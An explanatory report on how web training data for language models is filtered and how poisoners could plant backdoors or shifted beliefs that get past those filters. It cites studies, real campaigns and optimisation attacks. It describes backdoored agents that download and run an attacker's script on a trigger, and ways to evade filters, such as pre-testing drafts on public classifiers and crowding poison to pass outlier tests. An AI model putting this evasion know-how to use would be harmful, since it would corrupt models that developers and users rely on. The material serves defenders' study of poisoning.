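# Training-data filters as targets for data poisoners

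## How training data is filtered and how it is poisoned

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. It gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first round of training on trillions of words, mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to get content into a future model's training data. Data poisoning means planting such content to change what a model learns, and the planted content is called the poison.

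Before training on web data, developers run it through training-data filters, the rules and small models that determine which documents enter the training set. Most of these filters exist to remove junk. Several of the best known are public, including their thresholds, so a poisoner can run the same filter on a draft before posting it. How much that helps depends on how the filters work and what is required for poison to take effect.

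### From web page to training set

If an amateur baker posts an article on bread ovens, with reader comments underneath, its route into training data usually starts at Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been running since 2007. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, has to fetch the article and store its HTML. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents the rest of the route for FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that Hugging Face built from 96 of these snapshots.

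An extraction program pulls the article's text out of the HTML and drops menus and other boilerplate. A blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites. A small language identifier estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the page needs a score of at least 0.65. Further rules, borrowed from an older dataset, remove pages with heavy repetition or an unusual make-up. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these steps.

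The builders then removed near-duplicates. They computed a compact fingerprint of each document from its five-word sequences, grouped documents that were at least about 75% alike, and kept one at random from each group. They did this separately within each snapshot. When they had earlier deduplicated all 96 snapshots together, the text that remained in the old snapshot they examined was worse than the text they had removed. Deduplication reduced the total to 20 trillion tokens, and a final set of rules reduced it to 15 trillion. These rules remove a page if, for example, no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The baker's article would probably pass every step, even with the wrong oven temperatures, because no step tests whether a sentence is true.

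The comments under an article are collected along with it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a planted comment would reach the training data. They took real pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with poison of about 37 words, and ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset. Each figure below is a share of what reached the stage it describes.

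| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Page has a detectable comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes the language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The last figure is not negligible, given that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Poisoned comments also passed the filters about as often as the natural ones they replaced, probably because these filters score whole pages, so a short comment is kept or removed along with the article above it. The experiment was a simulation, and spam protection on live sites would block some of these comments before a crawler reached them.

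Deliberately bad text does reach these datasets. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run on their own websites. They found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl. One page from a "tarpit", software that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, was in FineWeb.

### Two public quality classifiers

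Such rules leave in a lot of text that is grammatical but useless. Developers therefore add a quality classifier, a model that scores how useful a document looks for training but does not check whether the document is malicious.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built one of the two best-known public examples as part of a project called DCLM. Their classifier uses fastText, a simple, fast method that scores a text from its words and word pairs. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negatives were random web pages that had already passed rule-based filters. The score therefore measures how much more a page looks like a tidy answer to a question than like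 an average web page. Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

They chose this recipe because models trained on the result did better. On an average of 22 benchmark tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with these positives and 35.7 with Wikipedia as the positive set. Loosening the cutoff to the top 20% lowered the score to 38.7. In a smaller comparison, the fastText classifier also beat the more compute-intensive method of asking a language model whether each page was helpful. Human judgments of quality were a poor guide to which pages made good training data, so checking the filter's work by eye may not be reliable.

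The second classifier produced FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues had a large model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Their prompt told it to add points for each criterion a page met and to focus on grade-school and middle-school material, so that abstracts of technical papers would not dominate the top scores. They then trained a small model to reproduce the ratings. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression on those numbers predicts the score. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the rated pages and tested it on the other 50,000.

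A page enters FineWeb-Edu if its rounded score is 3 or more. At that threshold, the small model's F1 score against the large model's ratings was 82% (F1 combines the share of accepted pages that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving pages that were accepted). A poisoner's page only has to score well with the small model, which doesn't always match the large one. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens at a threshold of 3 and 5.4 trillion at 2, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset built on FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu is still in use, for instance in the training data of *EngGPT2* (2026).

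### Why the filter has to be much cheaper than the model

It would be natural to ask why Penedo and colleagues did not let the 70-billion-parameter model rate every page. The obstacle is arithmetic. Training a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Reading a token without learning from it takes about 2 operations per parameter. Suppose a developer keeps one token in ten. To end up with D tokens, a filter with P parameters has to read 10D, at a cost of 20PD operations. The filter's cost relative to training is then

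20PD / 6ND ≈ 3.3 × P/N.

A filter as large as the model being trained would use more than three times as much compute as the training run. To keep filtering to 1% of training compute, the filter would have to be about one three-hundredth of the model's size. By the same estimate, Llama-3-70B would have needed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to read all of FineWeb, around twenty times what it took to train DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. Even the small FineWeb-Edu classifier used 6,000 H100 hours, not far below the 7,300 that Li and colleagues budget for training a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens.

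Developers can ease the compute limits on filtering by reusing one filtered dataset for many models and by running a filter that needs very little compute before one that needs much more. But the filter generally still has far less capacity than the model trained on the filtered data. A large model may learn something from a document that a linear classifier over word pairs cannot represent.

### Filters for hazardous topics and for poison

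Some filters serve a safety purpose and differ from quality classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. Documents with fewer than two terms from a blocklist pass immediately, and these make up roughly 92% of pretraining documents. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checks the rest, which took about 0.83% as much compute as training. Because the filter selects by subject matter, it may remove an honest virology paper, and it does not catch false claims about harmless subjects.

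Detecting poison is harder, because planted examples can be about any subject. There are three main approaches. Outlier tests flag statistically odd text, such as a word that makes an otherwise ordinary sentence much less predictable. Clustering methods run examples through a trained model, record its internal activations, and look for a small group that sits apart from the others with the same label, since examples that share a trigger often produce similar activations. This requires a model that has already learned from the suspect data or something close to it, which is awkward in pretraining. The third approach uses a language model to read each document and classify it as poisoned or clean.

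The evidence on whether language-model judges can catch subtle defects is discouraging, even though they look like a more obvious choice of filter as models improve. Zhang and colleagues had three people check text and code from a public poisoning service for false facts, misused programming interfaces and broken logic. The three agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Six language models working from the same written criteria agreed with the human labels at between 0.16 and 0.57. The study tested how well judges spot errors, and they might do better or worse at spotting a backdoor.

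Poison detectors are judged by their recall, the share of the poison they remove, and their false positive rate, the share of clean data they remove by mistake. DCLM's raw pool holds 200 billion web documents, so even a 1% false positive rate would discard about two billion clean ones, perhaps to catch a few hundred that are poisoned.

### What poison does to a model, and how much it takes

Some poisoners aim for general degradation, which makes a model worse at everything or at a broad skill such as programming. For example, Poison Fountain, a public service that Zhang and colleagues examined, serves crawlers plausible text and code full of mistakes. Others aim for a targeted error, where the model gives a wrong answer to one chosen question or task but behaves normally elsewhere. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so ordinary testing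 is unlikely to reveal it. A shifted belief needs no trigger and affects every user who asks about the subject, as when a model comes to favour one company's product.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the models tested, the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed about the same as model size increased. Until then, most researchers had measured the poison required as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models, trained on more text, were harder to attack. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every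 size tested, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The researchers saw the same pattern in follow-up experiments with a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and with fine-tuning (later training on a smaller, chosen dataset). In one fine-tuning test, they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, which had little effect on the attack success rate (the share of cases in which the model showed the planted behaviour).

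The result is robust within a narrow setting. The study tested simple behaviours, gibberish and language switching. It did not train the pretrained models further to turn them into assistants, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. A more important limit for this report is that the researchers placed the poison directly into the training data. Each poisoned document ended in several hundred random tokens, which a test for improbable wording might catch. Anthropic, which took part in the study, acknowledged in its own account that attackers' main difficulty is getting chosen content into a training set at all.

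The figure of 250 counts documents that reach the training data. Graf and colleagues combined it with their inclusion rate of 0.13%, which gives about 190,000 pages on which an attacker would have to attempt a comment. Automated posting could achieve that, but the estimate is not very reliable because the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the planted comments averaged about 37 words. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor.

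### Whether later training washes the poison out

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example answers and on pairs of better and worse responses. They usually control this data closely, but training on it may not remove the effects of poison that came in from the web. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then applied both kinds of fine-tuning. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect: a gibberish backdoor, a backdoor that makes the model repeat its private instructions, and a shifted belief about products and facts. The gibberish backdoor persisted even at 0.001% poison. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals, failed because the models had never properly learned the behaviour, not because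 fine-tuning removed it.

Shifted beliefs may be more fragile than that result suggests. Graf and colleagues trained smaller models on poison that favoured one brand over a rival. Before fine-tuning, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the gap was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies used different poison, training data and fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

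The most worrying evidence concerns agents, models that carry out actions such as running commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on FineWeb with 0.1% poison added, then used only clean data to turn each into a command-line agent, ending with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The poison was designed to make the agents download and run a script from the attacker's server when they saw a trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent did this on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent, so the attack grew stronger with model size over this range. Without the trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved, and their benchmark scores matched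 those of clean models.

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. This is a generous measure, but they argue that an attacker with many victims needs only one success. A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger, with a success rate of 10.5%. Their lowest poisoning rate, 0.0005%, amounted to 2,500 documents, so the main experiments used around half a million. At 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So far, the 250-document result does not carry over to behaviour of this kind.

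The format of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated transcripts in which an assistant performs the malicious action. Others stated the rule as a fact in plain prose, like technical documentation. With the file-path trigger, the prose version reached 92.7% on the largest model, while the transcripts reached 3.2%. Prose also gives a filter fewer cues, since it contains no chat formatting.

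### Getting accepted and still teaching

Evasion means changing an item so that a classifier accepts it while it still serves the attacker. A spammer has mostly succeeded once a message reaches the inbox. For a poisoner, evasion is only the first step, because the accepted document must still move the model's parameters in the intended direction despite the influence of billions of other documents, and strongly enough for the effect to survive later training.

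A little notation makes the link plain. Let n be the number of documents an attacker gets in front of the filter, p the pass rate (the share the filter lets through), and k the number the model has to see before it learns the behaviour. The attack needs

n × p ≥ k.

The share of poisoned documents that pass a filter is one minus the filter's recall. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. If an attacker submits 10,000 such documents, a filter with 97.5% recall lets 250 through, and it would need 99% recall to let through only 100. Hu and colleagues conclude from similar reasoning that filters would need near-perfect recall. An attacker who can post documents more cheaply than a developer can screen them raises the required recall further.

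Both p and k in the inequality depend on the text of the poison. Random characters teach a gibberish backdoor efficiently, but they are conspicuous. The baker's article, unedited, would pass easily but teach nothing the attacker wants. Every edit that makes poison look more like the article raises p, but it may also raise k by weakening what the poison teaches or making the trigger harder to pick out. If k rises faster than p, the filter has made the attack harder even though it lets documents through. The prose poison of Hu and colleagues suggests that poison can be both inconspicuous and effective, since their less conspicuous design was also the stronger one. But they added it to FineWeb after filtering, so its pass rate remains unmeasured.

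## When a filter counts as a target

Whether a filter is a target depends on how the poison came to meet its criteria. Hu and colleagues wrote their prose poison to read like technical documentation, which a quality classifier may accept whatever the writer's reasons. Even if the poison passed such a classifier nine times in ten, that alone would not make the classifier a target.

### Optimisation, selection and coincidence

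The most direct way for a poisoner to target a filter is to learn or guess how it works and change the content until it passes. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with a particular defence in mind.

Poisoned data can adapt to a filter through selection, even if no one knows how the filter works. Many people post poisoned data in different styles, the filter removes most of it, and people copy whatever they can see got through. After a few rounds, the surviving style may fit the filter as well as one designed for it.

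Content optimized for another purpose can also happen to fit a filter. Website owners have long written pages to rank well in search engines, and a page that answers a common question clearly might also score well with a classifier trained on tidy answers. Press releases are a documented case. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. Given a prompt from a press release by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the model reproduced the release almost word for word. It also reproduced phone numbers and addresses from releases that public relations firms had distributed. Those texts, or copies of them, had presumably passed Meta's filters, although the publicists were writing for journalists and search engines.

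A filter counts as a target when its decisions influence what poisoners submit, whether poisoners know those decisions, guess them, or only observe their effects. The test is whether people would have submitted different content if the filter had accepted different content. They would have under optimisation and selection, but under coincidence they would have submitted the same content with less success.

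The distinction matters to a developer who is about to change a filter. Content that passed the old filter by coincidence won't change in response to the new one, so the improvement should last. Optimised or selected content will change, so recall measured on the day of the switch will overstate what the filter catches a year later.

### Selection without anyone seeing the filter

Selection is the least intuitive of these routes, and a made-up example shows how fast it can work. Suppose poisoners write in two styles. Style A passes the filter 5% of the time and style B passes 40% of the time, but nobody knows this. At first, 10% of submissions are in style B. In each later round, poisoners copy the mix of styles among the submissions that passed the previous round.

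Of 1,000 submissions in the first round, 100 are in style B, and 40 of those pass. The other 900 are in style A, and 45 of those pass. Style B makes up 40 of the 85 survivors, or 47%, so it also makes up 47% of the next round's submissions.

| Round | Style B's share of submissions | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 47% | 21% |
| 3 | 88% | 36% |
| 4 | 98% | 39% |

The pass rate has more than quadrupled by the third round, and no one has seen the filter or improved a single document.

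Each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by the ratio of their pass rates, here 40/5 = 8, so B to A goes from 1:9 to 8:9 to 64:9. Because only the ratio of the pass rates affects this shift, a stricter filter that halved both, to 2.5% for A and 20% for B, would let through half as much poison in any given round but would not slow the shift towards B. If B passed 6% of the time instead of 40%, the multiplier would be 1.2, and B would need about twelve rounds to reach half of submissions.

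This kind of selection requires repeated rounds and a way for poisoners to see which documents passed. Without that information, they have nothing to copy, so B's share stays at 10% and the overall pass rate at 8.5%, however many rounds there are. Partial information slows the process. If only one new submission in ten copies a document that passed and the rest repeat the old mix, B's share after one round is 13.7% rather than 47%.

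Selection is also limited to the styles people have tried, so the pass rate in the example can't exceed 40% unless someone tries a third style. If people copy documents only because they passed, a style that passes but teaches the model nothing will spread as well as one that works.

Both requirements are hard to meet in pretraining. A round may take many months, because it includes crawling the web, filtering the result and releasing a dataset or a model. Seeing which pages survive the filter is even harder. A poisoner can look up a page in Common Crawl's public index, but Common Crawl stores pages before the training-data filters run, so a match only shows that the crawler fetched the page. The poisoner would have to find the page in a published filtered dataset or find its effects in a trained model.

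### Luck, exam questions and a test before posting

A junk page that passes by luck doesn't make the filter a target. If a filter lets through 5% of junk, 50,000 out of a million junk pages will pass, but the filter didn't influence what their owners wrote. The filter becomes a target if somebody notices which pages passed and starts to imitate them, because its accidental decision then affects what people submit next.

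Exam questions are a harder case, because the fit is strong and systematic. Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and copies of those questions circulate on the web. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) reports exact matches for about 1% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, in the training data of the first generation of OLMo, an open model. For the second generation, which trained on data filtered by the DCLM classifier, the figure was 24%. These are rough estimates, since some matches were generic phrases that would turn up anywhere.

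To find out whether quality classifiers could explain the increase, the team ran an experiment called benchmark-in-a-haystack. They took 15 questions from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (difficult science questions). They made each of these 35 questions into a separate document with any answer choices and the solution, and mixed the documents with 99,965 ordinary ones from FineWeb. Four classifiers then scored all 100,000 documents: the DCLM classifier, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, an older fastText classifier used to filter data for the first OLMo, and one the team had trained for its own models.

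The DCLM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also tended to rank benchmark questions highly, while the team's own classifier did not noticeably favour them. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and a leaked question is always among them, the question becomes about twenty times as common in the training data as in the raw pool. At DCLM's actual cutoff of 10%, it would become ten times as common.

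Godey and colleagues attribute this to each classifier's training data. A short question followed by a worked answer closely resembles the DCLM classifier's positive examples, and exam questions fit the FineWeb-Edu classifier's emphasis on educational value. The team's own labelling prompt asked about accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and didn't focus on teaching. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause by retraining one classifier on different examples. The sample was also small, and a leaked question on a real web page usually sits among other text, which could lower its score.

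Nobody wrote MMLU to get past a training-data filter, so by the counterfactual test the filter is not a target here. The filter may instead have been fitted to benchmarks. Li and colleagues chose their classifier because models trained on its output scored well on benchmarks, and a filter chosen that way could easily favour text that resembles benchmark questions. A document's text alone cannot establish whether the filter is a target. If a poisoner adopted the exam format because of this result, an identical document would count as an attack on the filter.

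In the remaining case, a poisoner runs a public classifier on a draft before posting it. The filter counts as a target here even if the poisoner never edits a word. Suppose 5% of the poisoner's drafts would pass. Without the test, the poisoner needs about twenty posts to get one through. With it, the poisoner discards about nineteen drafts in private and posts the one that passes. The pass rate of the posted text then rises from 5% to nearly 100%, provided the developer uses the same filter on the same text. The filter is still a target if the first draft passes, because the poisoner would have posted something else had it failed.

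Graf and colleagues allow for this in their threat model, which assumes that an attacker has no access to the developer's data or models but can run publicly released filters while drafting. But their measurements don't suggest that the planted comments were especially well suited to the filters. Among extracted comments, 5.5% of the planted ones survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of the natural ones. Privately testing a draft comment on its own would probably be less useful than in the example above, since the filters score the whole page.

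### Campaigns aimed at training data

Several campaigns in 2025 and 2026 tried to get content into AI systems, and at least two appear to have been aimed at training data. None shows signs of having tailored its content to a training-data filter.

Poison Fountain, a service launched around the start of 2026 with the stated aim of sabotaging models, comes closest. Participating website owners send AI crawlers to its feed of faulty text and code. The Register quoted a source who said its members work for major US AI companies, and Futurism repeated the claim. If that is true, they might know something about private filters, but there is no evidence that they have used such knowledge.

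Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026. They found a defect in 66.5% of the code samples they checked by hand. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the public filtering pipeline of StarCoder2, a family of open code models, compared with 95.0% of raw source code from GitHub.

Imitation of ordinary code explains that pass rate better than deliberate tuning to the pipeline does. The pipeline examines the form of code and does not test whether the code is correct, so anything that looks like ordinary code will pass about as often as ordinary code does. Tuning would be a more natural explanation if the poison passed more often than ordinary code, or had odd features that served no purpose except to raise its score. The 93.6% is also hypothetical, because StarCoder2's training code came from repositories, not web pages. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 of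 the feed's documents in Common Crawl.

The developer of Poison Fountain announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, which would have been enough rounds for selection or deliberate tuning, but the results of those rounds seem to be unknown. Of 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the output of such tools, 11 had posters asserting that it gets past training-data filters and 16 had posters expecting the filters to remove it. The community would probably be less divided if it could see which output passed the filters.

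Tarpits give clearer evidence against tuning. When Zhang and colleagues ran tarpit output through public filters, 16.4% passed, and a trivial punctuation change raised that to 91.9%. Anyone who had tuned the output against those filters would very likely have found that change. The makers had little reason to look for it, since a tarpit's main purpose is to waste a crawler's time.

Others get much faster feedback, but not from training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a technology journalist who published a page of invented claims about a hot-dog-eating championship and found leading chatbots repeating them within 24 hours. Despite the title, a day is far too short for a page to pass through crawling, filtering and pretraining, so the chatbots must have found it by searching the web. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of the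 Reddit group r/poisonai got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. DuckDuckGo said that its system had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. The group has 46,000 followers, and anyone can check its results by typing a question, so it meets the conditions for selection. But the selection favours whatever a search engine picks up, and any fit with a training-data filter would be a coincidence.

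The Pravda network is much larger, with roughly 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Similarweb data cited by The Decoder, its English homepage gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is one reason to suspect that the intended readers are machines. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models' answers. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

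DFRLab attributes this growth partly to the site's setup, which includes a sitemap that lists its pages for crawlers. This setup suits crawlers, but any site hoping to appear in search results might have it, and it gives no advantage with a quality classifier. The text also shows little sign of being tuned to a classifier, since the network mostly reposts material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

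It is unclear how much of this material gets through filters. Common Crawl archived the 40,000 pages before any developer's filters ran, and DFRLab could not test for memorised Pravda articles because the network published most of them after Llama's training data ends. Its results for other operations were erratic. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of that material. Common Crawl archived many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, without their text, because the text only loads when a browser runs the page's scripts and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. Glassbridge would have noticed this if it had tested its pages against even the first steps of a public pipeline.

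Some developers have started to filter against the Pravda network specifically. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed web domains sanctioned under EU law, including the network's, and filtered Russian-language data by topic. Rewording an article would not get it past a domain blocklist. If the network responded by moving the same articles to new domains, the blocklist would have become a target.

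## Poison built to satisfy a known filter

No campaign appears to have tuned its content to a training-data filter yet, but researchers have done so in the laboratory since about 2017. The best-known experiments predate current language models and attacked image classifiers and simple text classifiers. They still matter because they gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter, and a developer who publishes a filter has to plan for an attacker with that knowledge.

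### The attacker's problem

Suppose a company trains a model to separate spam from legitimate email, using emails that outsiders can send it. Before training, it runs the emails through a training-data filter. An attacker adds poison and wants the finished model to make as many mistakes as possible. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, treat this as an optimisation with two levels. Slightly simplified, it reads:

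choose X to maximise E(θ̂),

subject to |X| = ε|C| and X ⊆ F,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ X).

C is the clean training data and X is the poison. |C| and |X| are the numbers of examples in each, so ε is the attacker's budget. At ε = 0.03, the attacker adds three examples for every hundred clean ones. F is the set of all examples the filter would accept, so X ⊆ F means that all the poison passes. θ stands for the model's parameters, and θ̂ for their values after training. L is the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. E(θ̂) is the trained model's error on test data. For a backdoor, E would be the attack success rate instead.

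The outer level is the attacker's choice of X, and the inner level is the developer's training run. The attacker can influence E only through θ̂, and has to train the model again to find out how a given X changes θ̂. There are far too many candidates to try them all. In one dataset Koh and colleagues used, each email is a list of counts for 5,116 words, and a 3% budget allows about 124 poisoned emails, so the attacker has over 600,000 numbers to set. Such problems also tend to have many local optima, where every small change makes the attack worse but a very different X would be better.

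An exact calculation is even harder for neural networks because it would have to work backwards through every step of training, so every practical attack uses an approximation. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Witches' Brew* that even an earlier attack on image classifiers that looked only two training steps ahead needed as much computation as 8,893 passes over the training data.

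### Why outlier tests accept crowded poison

Koh and colleagues tested five filters. Each scored how unusual an example was and removed the most unusual 5% of each class.

| Filter | Which examples count as unusual |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Those whose fifth-closest neighbour is far away |
| Main patterns (SVD) | Those that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data |
| Training loss | Those that a model trained on all the data, poison included, fits badly |
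| Distance to centre | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class average, measured only along the line joining the two averages |

A small group of examples can make one another look normal to the first three filters. A single email that resembles nothing else in the data has no close neighbours, so the first filter removes it. If the attacker sends six copies, each has five neighbours at distance zero and passes. Copies also help against the next two filters. With enough copies, the email becomes one of the main patterns in the data. Fitting fifty copies of an example also reduces a model's total training loss more than fitting one, so the loss on those copies falls.

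It would be natural to expect a price for this, since poison crowded into one place might have less influence than poison spread over many. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, there is none. The proof assumes that F stays fixed and that each class's accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Under those conditions, any parameters the attacker can reach with some number of poisoned examples are also within reach using no more examples at only two distinct points, one in each class. (The proof allows fractional copies.)

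A developer could respond by deleting duplicates. Koh and colleagues point out that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy, so that the copies stay close together but are no longer identical. The noise might not be enough to get past deduplication like FineWeb's, which also removes near-copies. A poisoner would have to reword the copies thoroughly while keeping them close together by the outlier test's measure. This may be possible if the test compares meanings instead of words, but the 2018 experiments did not include rewording.

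Crowding doesn't help against the last two filters in the table, because the average of a large class hardly moves when 3% of the data is poison. The poison therefore has to lie near that average. For these filters, Koh and colleagues added the acceptance rule to the optimisation as a constraint.

### Three ways to approximate the answer

Their first attack uses influence functions, which estimate how the learned parameters would shift if one training example changed slightly. For a poisoned example x, the chain rule gives

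∂E/∂x = ∂E/∂θ̂ × ∂θ̂/∂x,

with a smooth loss standing in for the error count. The first factor is easy to compute from the test data. The second is the effect of one example on the outcome of training, and influence functions approximate it from the curvature of the training loss, without retraining for every small change. The attacker moves x in the direction that raises the error and, if the step leaves the accepted set, replaces x with the nearest accepted point. The curvature calculation makes this slow.

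The second attack works backwards from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that hold at the solution of an optimisation problem. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters for the model to learn. They should do badly on the test data but reasonably well on the clean training data, because otherwise a small amount of poison could not make training settle on them. When training has finished, the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out:

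(sum of loss gradients over C) + (sum of loss gradients over X) = 0.

Once the attacker has fixed the decoy parameters, the first sum is a known constant. The attacker then has to find examples that the filter accepts and whose gradients cancel that sum, or nearly cancel it. This problem no longer involves a training run, and for a support vector machine standard software can solve it quickly.

The third attack relies on minimax duality. It replaces the test error with the loss on the combined training data, so the attacker is trying to raise the same quantity that the developer is trying to lower:

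max over X of min over θ of L(θ; C ∪ X).

If the loss is convex, the attacker can swap the max and the min. The problem then becomes a loop: find the example the filter accepts that the current model fits worst, update the model, and repeat. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang introduced this method in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), but it is weak against a training-loss filter, which removes badly fitted examples. The 2018 version also requires each example to have a low loss under the decoy parameters. If the attack succeeds, the model ends up near those parameters and no longer fits the poison badly.

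### What the attacks achieved

The two text datasets were emails from the energy company Enron, labelled as spam or legitimate, and film reviews from IMDB, labelled as positive or negative. Without poison, the error was about 3% on Enron and 12% on IMDB. The figures below are for 3% poison. Koh and colleagues tested each attack against the five filters one at a time and took the lowest resulting error.

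| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT conditions | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Minimax | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The strongest attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. On Enron, it added about 124 poisoned emails to 4,137 clean ones.

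Attacks that ignored the filters did much worse, and none of the earlier methods that Koh and colleagues tried could evade them. The usual gradient-based attack could not raise the Enron error above 10%, even after the team modified it to keep its poison within the centre and slab filters. The 2017 minimax attack also reached only 10% with the training-loss filter in place. A developer who had tested the five filters only against existing attacks would have overestimated the protection they gave.

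The adaptive attacks did not succeed on every dataset. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, the influence attack had no appreciable effect, and on pictures of dogs and fish it raised the error from 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is easier to attack because it has more dimensions and its classes are harder to separate, but they leave the question open.

These attackers also knew the clean training data, the test data, the training procedure and the rules of all five filters. They only didn't know which filter the developer would use, so they built poison to pass every one. When the team changed the developer's training algorithm or loss function without telling the attackers, the attacks stayed effective against four of the filters. But the training-loss filter now reduced the damage considerably, because its scores depend on a model that the attackers had guessed wrongly.

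A web poisoner could learn F from a public filter, but not C or the developer's training procedure, and so would lack most of this knowledge. The poison was also easier to make than web text would be, because the attackers only had to choose word counts, not write an email that matched them. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that such an example might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, which would make it much harder to get past the language and quality filters applied to web datasets.

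### Fixed filters and fitted filters

So far F has been a fixed set. This is accurate for a filter like the DCLM classifier, which its developers trained once and released, so a document gets the same score whatever else is in the pool. But developers fit outlier tests to the incoming data, including the poison. The accepted set is then F(C ∪ X), and the poison can move the boundary it has to stay inside.

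How far poison can move a filter's boundary depends on the type of test and the attacker's budget. Suppose the clean examples of a class average zero on some measure and all the poison sits at 10. If the poison equals 3% of the clean data, the class average moves to 0.3/1.03, or about 0.29, and a filter that measures distance from the average hardly changes. If the poison equals 30% of the clean data, the average moves to 3/1.3, or about 2.3, which puts it much closer to the poison.

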